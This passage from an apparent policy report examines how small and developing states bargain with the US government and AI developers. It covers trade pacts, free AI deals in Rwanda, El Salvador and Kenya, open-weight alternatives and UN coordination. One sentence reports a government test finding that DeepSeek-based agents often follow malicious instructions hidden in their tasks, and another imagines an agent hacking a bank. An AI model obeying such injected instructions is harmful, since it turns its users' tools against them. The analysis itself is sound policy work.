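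The US government had other ways to impose tariffs. It introduced a temporary 10 percent global tariff, and when that expired on 24 July it put tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on 60 economies over forced labour, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026). Malaysia's rate is 10 percent. The government imposed the new tariffs under Section 301, which it also used for the tariff on Brazil. Both agreements expressly leave the United States free to add tariffs against unfair trade practices, so neither country secured a firm limit on its tariffs by signing.

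Malaysia's agreement takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures. Malaysia had not ratified it by June 2026. In July the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, promised assessments and talks with members of parliament before any decision (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026). Malaysia does not appear to have ratified it since, so its digital commitments are not yet in force.

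Indonesia's agreement takes effect 90 days after the same exchange of notices. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said in February that both countries would carry out their domestic procedures "in the coming weeks", but it is unclear whether Indonesia has completed them. CCIA calls all ten agreements binding trade commitments. That describes the wording of the promises, which bind a country only once its agreement is in force.

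### Indonesia's draft AI regulations

By late June 2026, Indonesia's communications ministry had sent drafts of two presidential regulations to the State Secretariat, which handles documents for the president. One covers AI ethics and the other sets out a national AI roadmap for 2026–2029. Juwita (2026), in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*, reported that the drafts set broad principles and aim to attract investment in talent and infrastructure.

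Broad ethical principles would not conflict with any of the digital clauses. The roadmap would be more likely to conflict with them, for instance if it required companies to keep data in Indonesia or favoured Indonesian models over American ones. The president can issue both regulations without a vote in parliament, but a presidential regulation can't create criminal offences. Heavy penalties for developers would need a statute.

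American companies still had reason to lobby over the drafts, because ministries would later turn the principles into detailed rules. It is unclear how much the lobbying changed the text, or whether President Prabowo Subianto has issued either regulation. The drafts' mild approach can't be attributed to the trade agreement, because Indonesia had preferred ethical guidance to binding AI rules since at least 2023, when the ministry issued a circular on AI ethics.

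### What the two governments gained and gave up

Malaysia's trade ministry presents the agreement as a way to stabilise trade after the United States raised tariffs (MITI's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*). In April 2025 Washington had announced rates of 24 percent for Malaysia and 32 percent for Indonesia, so 19 percent was an improvement, and some goods were to be exempt from the reciprocal tariff. Malaysia had never enacted a digital services tax as such (KPMG, 2025), and giving one up would have seemed a small concession to a government with many jobs in export factories.

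The text gives less support to hopes of investment and chips. Malaysia agreed to facilitate about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years, while the United States agreed only to "consider supporting" projects in Malaysia through its finance agencies. Malaysia must also align with all American export controls in force, but Washington only "may take such cooperation into account" when it applies its export controls, which leaves the decision on chips with American officials.

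Tariff relief has also become uncertain. In late November 2026 Malaysia was one of 14 economies facing further tariffs, this time over excess industrial capacity, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026). Washington had proposed 18 to 25 percent for Malaysia. Johari said on 1 December that an 18 percent tariff would bring the total to 28 percent (The Star's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%* (2026)). That exceeds the 24 percent Malaysia faced before it negotiated.

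Signing may still have helped a little. Malaysia promised in its agreement to ban imports made with forced labour, and its forced-labour tariff is at the bottom of the range, but nobody outside the US government can say whether the promise lowered the rate.

Indonesian critics warned that their country's agreement could weaken local control over data, erode publishers' rights and favour American technology companies (Khalisha, 2026, *US trade push rings alarm on data sovereignty, media control*). The agreement's text largely supports them on data and on payments to publishers. The complaint about favouring American companies is weaker as a criticism of the digital chapter, which mostly requires equal treatment, although this rules out some ways of helping a young local industry catch up. None of the three is a strong safety objection, because Indonesia could still require testing, incident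 reports and safeguards.

The critics' better argument is that a ministry can't know in advance how Washington will interpret "discriminate" or "essential U.S. interests", and that exporters worried about a tariff would have a reason to lobby against the AI law.

Malaysia has so far kept some leverage by not ratifying the pact it signed in 2025. Its trade with the United States still grew 10.1 percent in the first four months of 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reported that Johari now wants a total tariff of no more than 19 percent and argues that Malaysia should keep the benefit of having been "among the first nations to sign". Talks are due to run until March 2027. Malaysia could offer to ratify the pact, bringing its digital clauses into force, in return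 for that ceiling. But it would need a firmer promise than the one it signed, because the current text would let Washington raise the tariff again.

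## What governments get from agreements with AI developers

Malaysia and Indonesia made their commitments to Washington, but many governments also deal with AI companies directly. Rwanda gets free use of Anthropic's Claude for some teachers and civil servants. El Salvador has agreed to put xAI's Grok in its public schools, and Kenya has spent more than two years trying to get a data centre from Microsoft and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. None of these governments appears to have published a full contract. The announcements describe the benefits in detail and leave out most of the terms that would matter in a dispute:

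| | Rwanda and Anthropic | El Salvador and xAI | Kenya, Microsoft and G42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2025; expanded February 2026 | December 2025 | May 2024 |
| Company's promise | Claude for teachers and government developers, training, help with health goals | Grok tutoring for over a million students in more than 5,000 schools | A $1 billion data centre and cloud services |
| Government's side | Policy guidance, institutional support, access to schools | Access to schools, joint development | Companies wanted guaranteed purchases; Kenya offered less |
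| Price to the government | Nothing for the 2025 deal; otherwise not public | Not public | Size of the guarantee not public |
| Duration | Three years; one year of Claude for each trained teacher | Two years | Not public |
| Data | Must follow Rwandan rules; details not public | Joint datasets; ownership not public | Not public |
| Exclusivity, liability and exit | Not public | Not public | Not public |
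| Delivered by early December 2026 | Tutor launched; first-year results reported | Extent of Grok's use in schools unclear | No data centre |

### Rwanda's free access to Claude

Rwanda's arrangement began as an education project. Up to 2,000 educators and a small group of civil servants take a course on generative AI taught by ALX, an African training company, and those who finish it get a year of Claude. Anthropic pays to run the models. Rwanda's Ministry of Education announced in *ALX, Anthropic, and The Government of Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative* that the government "will not bear any financial commitments". At $20 a month, a common price for a chatbot subscription, 2,000 year-long licences would be worth $480,000, though serving those teachers probably costs Anthropic less.

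On 17 February 2026, Rwanda and Anthropic signed a three-year memorandum of understanding, a statement of intended cooperation that usually creates no enforceable duties. It confirms the education deal and extends it to health and government software. Anthropic promised to support Rwanda's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and maternal deaths. It also promised government developers training, credits and access to Claude Code, its programming tool. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI for health*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, describes the same three areas and likewise gives no price or exit terms.

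The memorandum has no fixed numerical targets, according to The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper. Elizabeth Kelly, who runs the Anthropic team responsible for the project, told the paper that Rwanda's own development benchmarks would be the measure of success. Using its own benchmarks suits a country that wants to set its own priorities, but the lack of fixed targets makes the agreement almost impossible to breach. If malaria declines by 2029, it will also be hard to tell how much Claude contributed.

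Officials told the paper that all uses must comply with Rwanda's data protection policies. A 2021 Rwandan law requires organisations to get authorisation before storing personal data abroad, which could apply if the health ministry sent patient records to Claude. The announcements do not specify whether Anthropic may train on what teachers and health workers type, or who would compensate a patient harmed by a wrong answer.

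The most visible product so far is Chidi, a tutor that ALX built on Claude. It asks students guiding questions and avoids direct answers. ALX launched the programme in Kigali on 17 November 2025, and its learners across Africa had more than 1,100 conversations with Chidi in two days. That shows curiosity about a new tool, but not that students learned more. The partners reported first-year results in late November 2026, according to Whitehead's *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership* (2026).

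### Grok in El Salvador's schools

El Salvador's agreement is much larger, at least as announced. xAI (2025) said it would deploy Grok in more than 5,000 public schools over two years, with tutoring that follows the national curriculum and adapts to each student. The company and the government would also create "new methodologies, datasets, and frameworks" for using AI in classrooms elsewhere. President Nayib Bukele called the country "a testbed for innovation".

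The datasets could be El Salvador's most valuable contribution. Records of how a million children learn, make mistakes and respond to explanations would help xAI improve a product it could sell to other governments. If the unpublished terms give El Salvador no share of the data or of later sales, it may be trading its students' data for the tutoring, even if the software is free.

It is unclear how much of the programme exists. In late August 2026, Bukele promised "fantastic news" about Grok in schools in reply to a post by Elon Musk (Martínez, 2026, *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas*). About a week later, he said that 171 pilot schools with AI tutors had reached German and Swedish levels on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds (Minero, 2026, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*).

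We can't simply credit xAI with those results. The school reform has World Bank support and began with ten schools in 2024, more than a year before the Grok announcement, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). It now aims to reach about 500,000 students, half the number xAI promised. Graterol writes in *Bukele apuesta por la inteligencia artificial para “transformar la educación pública”* that the pilot combined technology with teacher training, new teaching methods and closer monitoring of students. Any of these could have raised scores, and the pilot schools may already have been stronger.

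### Kenya and the purchase guarantee

President William Ruto announced the Kenyan project during a state visit to Washington in May 2024. The data centre would run on geothermal power at Olkaria, about 100 kilometres from Nairobi, and provide cloud services to government and business, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). G42 was to lead construction of the building, which would house Microsoft's cloud.

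The companies then asked Kenya to pay for a certain amount of computing capacity every year. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Kenya could not offer a guarantee at the level Microsoft requested, and the talks broke down (*Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*, Kenyan public bodies would have had to buy the guaranteed capacity.

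A guarantee of this kind moves the risk of low demand from the company to taxpayers. If, hypothetically, Kenya promised to buy $50 million of computing a year and its ministries needed only $20 million, the treasury would pay $30 million a year for unused computing. It would also have a strong reason to push every ministry onto Microsoft's cloud, even where another supplier was better.

Ruto instead attributed the delay to electricity, saying that Kenya would have to "switch off half the country" to power the centre, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. The Mount Kenya Times reports that the centre would need roughly a third of installed capacity, and that Treasury clearance and the terms of the guarantee are unresolved. The explanations are compatible, since a smaller centre would need both less electricity and a smaller guarantee.

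Quartz (2026) reported that John Tanui, the senior civil servant at the information ministry, maintained that the project was still active and talks had not ended. Kenya has avoided a large liability but has no data centre. Refusing a long guarantee was probably sensible unless the government had firm evidence of demand, because the guarantee would have been hard to undo and a smaller project is still possible.

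### What a free start can cost later

When the free year ends, a Rwandan teacher who relies on Claude will have to pay for it, stop using it or switch to another chatbot. Switching is easy for one teacher, because writing a lesson plan with one chatbot is much like writing it with another, but it is harder for a whole school system. If each of 2,000 teachers needed one day to learn a new tool, the ministry would lose 2,000 working days and have to rewrite its training materials.

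Switching is harder for software built around a model. Suppose a health ministry uses Claude to flag women who need a follow-up test for cervical cancer. A replacement might be equally accurate on average but miss different women, so the ministry would have to repeat its clinical testing before switching. It would have to do some of this work even if it stayed with Anthropic, because developers retire old models. The work involved in switching makes leaving less attractive, so the government can demand less when it renews the agreement.

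Training does not have to tie a country to one product. Rwanda is evidently free to use other suppliers, at least in education. Its education ministry also works with MIT RAISE, a university programme that teaches people how to use and question AI. The first round of training reached more than 5,000 teachers by the end of 2025, according to MIT RAISE, over twice the number the Anthropic deal covers. In October 2026 the ministry expanded a separate partnership with the British company Efekta Education (*Efekta Expands Partnership with Rwandan Government to Boost the English Proficiency*, 2026).

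The effect on regulation is harder to observe. Under the 2025 deal, a working group of ALX, Anthropic and the government records lessons from the pilot to inform Rwanda's national policy on AI in education. Anthropic has information about Claude that officials need, but it has an interest in rules that favour its product. A ministry that depends on a company for free software and technical advice may hesitate to investigate it.

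El Salvador is not a clear example of this, because it was friendly to AI companies before it agreed to put xAI's Grok in schools. It had just made that agreement when Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked the chatbot over sexual images. But its AI law, which aims to promote development as well as manage risks, dates from early 2025, months before the deal. Morrison Foerster (2026) describes a national AI agency that supervises developers and also works within a framework for cooperating with them. The deal may make the agency less willing to act against xAI, but no public case shows this.

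### Measured benefits

The argument for such deals is that a poor country gets something useful now, at little or no cost, and can learn what it needs before it buys. There is some good evidence that AI tools can help in schools and clinics, though it comes from projects outside these deals.

The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* describes a six-week after-school pilot in Edo State, Nigeria, in which secondary-school students used a chatbot with guidance from teachers. In a randomised evaluation, these students learned much more than a comparison group. World Bank researchers compared the gain to one and a half to two years of typical progress, according to Ya Libnan's *Six weeks, remarkable progress* (2026). The comparison group received only its usual schooling, however, so part of the gain may come from the six weeks of extra teaching. A trial that gave both groups the extra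 lessons, but only one group the chatbot, would isolate the chatbot's effect.

Brazil tested Letrus, an AI tool that gives feedback on essays, before buying it. Vota (2026) recounts in *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?* that economists randomised which of 178 public schools got the tool. Students' essay scores improved modestly, and a version that added human graders worked no better than the cheaper automated one. A government can use a result like that to turn down the more expensive version.

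In health, the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health worked with OpenAI to test an assistant that warned clinicians about possible mistakes. Their 2025 study covered 39,849 patient visits in 15 Nairobi clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not clearly differ between the two groups. OpenAI helped run the study, so an independent repeat would be useful, but the result is encouraging for Rwanda's health plans.

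Evidence for savings in public administration is much weaker. Rwanda plans to give its developers Claude Code, and they may well work faster with it, but no one has published measurements showing that any of the three agreements has made government services cheaper or quicker.

### Offers from China, India and the Gulf

A government that dislikes an American company's terms has more alternatives than it did a few years ago. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, attributes this to China, India and the Gulf states expanding what they offer.

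China has the broadest offer. An Aspen Digital essay describes how DeepSeek, Baidu and Huawei sell ready-made systems, from translation to city surveillance, that customers can run without much expertise. The essay warns that these systems make governments dependent on Chinese suppliers and can give those suppliers sensitive data. The warning fits a data centre that Huawei builds and maintains, but it applies much less to a Chinese open-weight model that a ministry runs on its own machines, because the ministry keeps both the data and a working copy of the model.

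India mostly offers experience and applications. In February 2026 it joined Italy and Kenya in a plan to spread voice-based AI in African areas with poor internet connections. Roy Chaudhury (2026) reports in *India, Italy, and Kenya partner to drive sovereign AI adoption across Africa* that the partners emphasise local languages and data ownership. A farmer who can't read could use such a service, so in some districts it is more useful than a better model that works mainly through text. India's subsidised computing is harder to copy because it relies on a large budget, many engineers and a strong position with suppliers, which smaller countries lack, as Sharma and Munga (2026) point out in *South-South AI Collaboration*.

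The Gulf states have money and energy, but their capital doesn't necessarily come on easier terms. In Kenya, G42 joined Microsoft in asking for the guarantee. Because the two companies are partners, a country that chooses G42 may get an American cloud anyway.

### How good a fallback open-weight models are

Running an open-weight model costs less than many ministries might expect. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, so the model fits on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have a combined 1,128 gigabytes of memory. Such a server costs roughly $300,000 and could probably serve a few thousand occasional users. Its price is less than that of one year of Claude subscriptions for 2,000 teachers at the ordinary rate. Electricity, repairs, a backup machine and salaries could easily make the server more expensive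 than the subscriptions, and many newer models are larger.

A ministry that has a contract with an American AI company can call the company when something breaks. If it downloads a model instead, it has to hire local specialists or pay a foreign firm, and skilled people may be scarcer than chips. In a column published as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), Carl Mabuka recalls looking for someone to adapt a model so that it sounded natural in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, and finding two people in Kigali who could do it, both fully booked for the year.

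Smaller models may be enough for some tasks. Sharma and Munga describe InkubaLM, a compact South African model that handles translation for languages such as Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba and can run on modest local devices. It is designed for a few language tasks and could not replace Claude for programming, but a clinic could use it to translate a leaflet.

Security is a more serious worry when a model can act on a user's behalf. In September 2025 an American government testing centre found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. Newer Chinese models may do better, and the centre belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports. A ministry should still run such a test itself before it lets any model read emails or move money. Running the model locally keeps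 data from its developer but does not stop this kind of attack.

Except in the most demanding security work, these open-weight models still give a small state an alternative to paying whatever Anthropic or xAI asks when a free period ends. But the threat to switch is only credible if officials have tried the alternative. A ministry that keeps an open-weight pilot running alongside Claude would know what it would lose by switching and could show Anthropic that it was ready to leave.

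### How American rules affect who can host models

A country can run an open-weight model within its borders if it can get enough chips. It also needs the developer's consent to host Claude or another closed model. The US government influences both chip supply and developers' consent, because the best AI chips are mostly American designs and the developers are American companies.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries, including Kenya, India and Brazil, could import. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. Older controls still required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to China and some other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top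 chips each to G42 and the Saudi company Humain. Gulf offers of computing power therefore depend partly on American permission. The Commerce Department has also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips may violate US export controls, which makes the Chinese alternative riskier for anyone who does business with the United States.

Small purchases are usually easier. Under the rules that remained after May 2025, Rwanda would generally not have needed an American licence to buy one server of the kind described above, though it would still have had to find a seller and pay. The controls matter more to a country that wants to host a regional data centre, and they have changed so often that investors can't count on the current rules lasting.

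In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote AI exports by supporting packages that combine American chips, cloud services, models and applications. Munga (2026), in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, reports that several agencies can help finance these packages and that the Export-Import Bank has pledged loans, loan guarantees and credit insurance. Cheaper finance could help a project like Kenya's, but it would not create customers for the computing capacity, and Microsoft and G42 wanted Kenya to bear the risk of having too few. A country that buys every layer from one group of companies will also find it harder to replace any one supplier.

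Washington has paired the programme with "Technology Prosperity Deals", which are meant to align technical standards, support joint research and expand American AI exports. It had signed four by June 2026, the first with Britain. Munga recommends one for Kenya. These deals are non-binding memorandums, so a Kenyan version might attract investors and finance but would not guarantee access to chips or models. A data centre in Kenya would not guarantee access either, because Microsoft would still have to obey an American order like the one that shut off Anthropic's best models in June 2026.

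### Terms a small state should ask for

The most useful terms limit what the government loses if it leaves. Other buyers have obtained versions of several of them:

| Term | What it would change | Who has obtained something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Short contracts with several suppliers | Keeps alternatives in use | US federal agencies |
| Limited rights over local data | Stops the supplier from reusing it freely | Institutions contributing to LatAm-GPT |
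| An independent trial before expansion | Shows whether the product is worth its price | Public schools in Brazil |
| Public control over price and access | Keeps subsidised computing available to local users | India |
| A fixed renewal price, notice of withdrawal and help with moving | Makes leaving affordable | No public example in the three agreements |
| Incident reports and compensation for harm | Gives injured people someone to claim from | No public example in the three agreements |

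The American government got especially low prices. In 2025 its agencies got Grok for 42 cents, Google's models for 47 cents, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's for $1, Fortune (2025) reported. The contracts were short so that no single model would dominate, and Grok's was the longest at 18 months. Rwanda can't match the American government's buying power, but it already pays nothing for its education deal. It could also sign short contracts with several suppliers, which takes planning more than money.

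LatAm-GPT, a language model project coordinated by Chile's national AI centre, offers a precedent for data agreements. According to Sharma and Munga, more than 30 institutions contribute datasets under licences that define how others may use them, and the contributors typically keep ownership. El Salvador could ask xAI for the same terms for its classroom data, but this would be harder to negotiate because xAI is a company with a product to sell, while LatAm-GPT's partners share a public purpose.

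Because India's government funds its computing programme, it can decide who may use the machines and at what price, even though private companies own and run them. It also takes a stake of about 2 to 4 percent in the startups it subsidises. Few small states could fund such a programme alone, but a government that gives a data centre cheap land or a tax break could ask for reserved computing time in return.

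A country like Rwanda should negotiate the renewal price and exit terms first, because the developer gives up little by promising them at the start, and they become harder to win once ministries depend on the product. Rwanda is building an institution that could negotiate them. Its cabinet approved a national AI agency in June 2026, and in October the president appointed officials to run the agency's operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

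Kenya has a similar opportunity. It has signed a joint declaration with Anthropic on skills, research, safety and public services, as Nyambura reported in *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*. Philip Thigo, the country's technology envoy, wants "a different model for working with frontier AI companies", according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation*. Publishing the terms of any contracts that follow would be an easy way to start, and would let the next government see what Anthropic has already agreed to.

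## Developing countries bargain as a group

Rwanda, Kenya and El Salvador each negotiated alone with companies that could do without their business. That gives small countries a reason to make their demands together, and the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026 gave them a chance to do so. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the speakers disagreed widely about what to demand, and the organisations their governments share have almost no power over developers.

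### What seven governments asked for

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from that week. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted AI to follow rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Her demand concerns who writes the rules and leaves their content open. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so it has little chance of influencing the rules except in a forum where every country has a seat.

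South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, made a similar demand for his whole continent, saying "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules". He linked this demand to Africa's minerals, which he wanted Africans to process as well as mine. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, also mentioned minerals, including cobalt, but her main concern was access. "The digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide," she said, and she backed a proposed UN fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity.

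At a Security Council briefing, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Radio Pakistan, *DPM reaffirms Pakistan’s commitment to international cooperation on AI*, 2026). If a few countries agree to slow down, they could keep the best models for themselves in the meantime. Pakistan had a recent reason to worry about this. When Anthropic expanded access to Mythos in June, press reports named 14 countries, and India was the only developing country among them.

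Nigeria objected to starting from AI's dangers. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement. He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but put more weight on its uses in medicine, farming and education. Nigeria is still willing to regulate technology companies, and has fined Meta $220 million.

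Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went much further. To attract investment, he promised not to regulate pre-emptively and offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies operating with AI agents. His offer directly contradicts what Mottley wants. Two months later, an interviewer asked her whether a frontier developer should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and she said yes.

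India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", including by developing its own models. The Indian government is paying for 20 model projects, so a strict rule for developers could bind Indian companies as well as American ones.

Suppose somebody proposed that a UN body test every frontier model before release. Barbados might accept if it had helped write the tests. Pakistan would want guaranteed access to approved models. Argentina would almost certainly refuse, and Nigeria and India might too if the tests delayed models they wanted to use or build.

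Nearly all of these governments could support a request for money, computing power and training, but it would mostly be directed at rich governments and donors. Developers have little reason to resist it, because it would bring them customers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has said that AI needs to spread faster in the Global South.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway launched the most specific demand of the week. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three parts:

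- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

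Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed at the launch. William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa were the clearest Global South signatories. Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore also signed, but whether they count depends on how loosely one defines the Global South, since Singapore and the Gulf states are rich. Of the seven governments quoted above, only South Africa's was among the first signatories. Brazil and Indonesia did not sign at the launch either.

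By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had backed the call, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). It is unclear how many of the later signatories are developing countries.

Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) notes that the 26-country call is not binding and that neither the United States nor China had joined by 25 September. What the call describes as "mandatory" therefore will not bind a developer until a government with power over that developer puts it into law. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that week that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An international institution could still do useful research without American support, but it could not inspect a laboratory in California without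 the company's permission.

Ruto signed the call only weeks before a Kenyan Senate committee rejected a demanding AI bill. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the committee worried mostly about the cost to Kenyan startups, while the call would put the main burden on foreign companies that train frontier models. Kenya also gave up very little by signing.

### A right to switch off

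Barbados and the UN hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and wanted member states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already told reporters that the framework would not be a treaty or regulation. Countries could use it as a basis for their own safety institutions.

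Mottley wanted something firmer. She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a developer's models in an emergency, and said it had to be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A government can write such a term into its own contracts, and a developer would lose little by agreeing. The switch would help if a model inside a Barbadian ministry misbehaved, but it would not stop an attack on a Barbadian bank by an agent that somebody else was running in another country, because Barbados would not be the customer.

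France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that governments should pressure developers directly by making them accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. If the larger signatories made this a legal requirement, a developer that refused would lose far more than it would if Barbados alone shut it out. Barbados might benefit without taking part if the developer made the same changes everywhere.

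### What the joint bodies can do

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all governments. Its first meeting, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a discussion on AI. The meeting helped them because a government has to know what others want before it can form a coalition with them.

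But the Dialogue can't order anyone to do anything. Its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss cooperation and share good practice. The co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of the July meeting. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that they saw four areas of "emerging convergence", including the need to address gaps in computing power, data and skills. The next meeting is due in New York in May 2027.

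The other bodies have fewer members, and only ASEAN's agreement is meant to be binding:

| Body or text | Members | Legal force | Duty on a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | None | None |
| African Union's Continental AI Strategy (2024) | 55 states | Policy guidance | None until a state passes its own law |
| BRICS leaders' statement on AI (2025) | 10 or 11 states, depending on whether one counts Saudi Arabia | Political declaration | None |
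| World AI Cooperation Organization | Led by China; extent of membership unclear | Proposed for cooperation, not regulation | None known |
| ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement | Southeast Asian states | Meant to bind governments once in force | Only through national law |

The African Union's ministers endorsed an AI strategy in July 2024. It encourages states to write AI policies and laws and may save small ministries some work, but it places no binding obligations on companies.

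BRICS leaders agreed in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance, and they called for wider access to the technology. But China, a BRICS member, hosts frontier developers such as DeepSeek, and the other members could hardly use the group to bargain with them. They could still use Chinese models as an alternative when they bargain with OpenAI.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The proposal has appeal for governments that fear being excluded from AI. In September 2026 Pakistan backed a China-led initiative for AI cooperation, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). An organisation that spreads Chinese models and training could give a poor country a better alternative if talks with other developers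 fail, but it would be ill-suited to limiting Chinese developers.

ASEAN's agreement comes closest to binding law. Negotiators announced in October 2025 that they had substantially concluded it, and they planned to sign it in 2026. It covers areas such as electronic payments, data flows, online trade and cooperation on AI. It would oblige governments to make their digital rules more compatible, but it would not require a developer such as xAI to test an image generator. ASEAN's separate 2024 guide to AI governance and ethics is voluntary.

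### Pooling markets

Small countries could gain from pooling their markets even if the combined market was still small, because some compliance costs are fixed. In the earlier hypothetical example, a country where a developer makes $1 million in profit can't demand a representative and an audit that cost $2 million. If ten such countries accepted one shared representative and one audit, the developer would pay $2 million to keep $10 million in profit, and would probably stay.

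Bargaining as a group only works if the ten countries have the same rule. If each wants its own form of audit, the developer again has to pay for ten audits. The countries also need someone to enforce the rule for all of them, because each government has a reason to leave enforcement to the others. Suppose the ten threaten to block a chatbot until its developer fixes a flaw in the model. Once the developer fixes it, users everywhere benefit, including those in countries that never blocked the chatbot. Each government would therefore prefer to keep the service running while the other nine block it and anger their voters. The developer can strengthen this incentive by offering one of them free subscriptions.

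The European Union solves both problems with a single AI law and a Commission that can fine the developers of general-purpose models. The African Union has no equivalent, and its record with digital treaties suggests that one would take a long time. It adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014 but didn't get the 15 ratifications needed for it to take effect until 2023. At that pace, an AI treaty that African leaders adopted today would take effect in 2035.

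A regional regulator would be quicker to use. The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA) has 21 members, including Kenya, Rwanda and Congo. Its competition authority also protects consumers and can fine companies up to 10 percent of their turnover in the region. The authority could plausibly act against a developer that misled customers or shut out rivals, but it has no mandate to test models for dangerous capabilities. Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest markets, are not COMESA members.

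Even a fully united bloc could have limited bargaining power. Africa's economies combined are smaller than India's, and India's size did not protect it from the shutdown of June 2026. ASEAN's combined economy is about as large as India's, but ASEAN decides by consensus and its members' circumstances differ. Vietnam has a binding AI law, while Malaysia has an unratified trade pact that would require it to consult the United States before entering some new digital agreements.

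In the most effective joint action so far, the Philippines followed Indonesia and Malaysia in blocking Grok, with no need for an ASEAN agreement. Copying a neighbour is probably the best model for problems that are easy to see, because it requires no treaty or common enforcer.

Countries could also share tests at little cost. A November brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI recommends testing models in local languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them. Swahili speakers live in Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and Congo, so one good set of Swahili tests would serve all four governments, which could all present a developer with the same documented failures. Few governments could do this testing alone at present. Low-income countries have six computer security incident response teams in total, compared with 500 in high-income countries, according to World Bank figures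 that Gill cited.

### Cobalt as leverage

Lamola and Suminwa suggested a different kind of power, in which mineral exporters would use their minerals to get a better place in the AI economy. This can work only if an exporter controls a supply that buyers can't soon replace, and if the buyers it hurts are able to give it what it wants.

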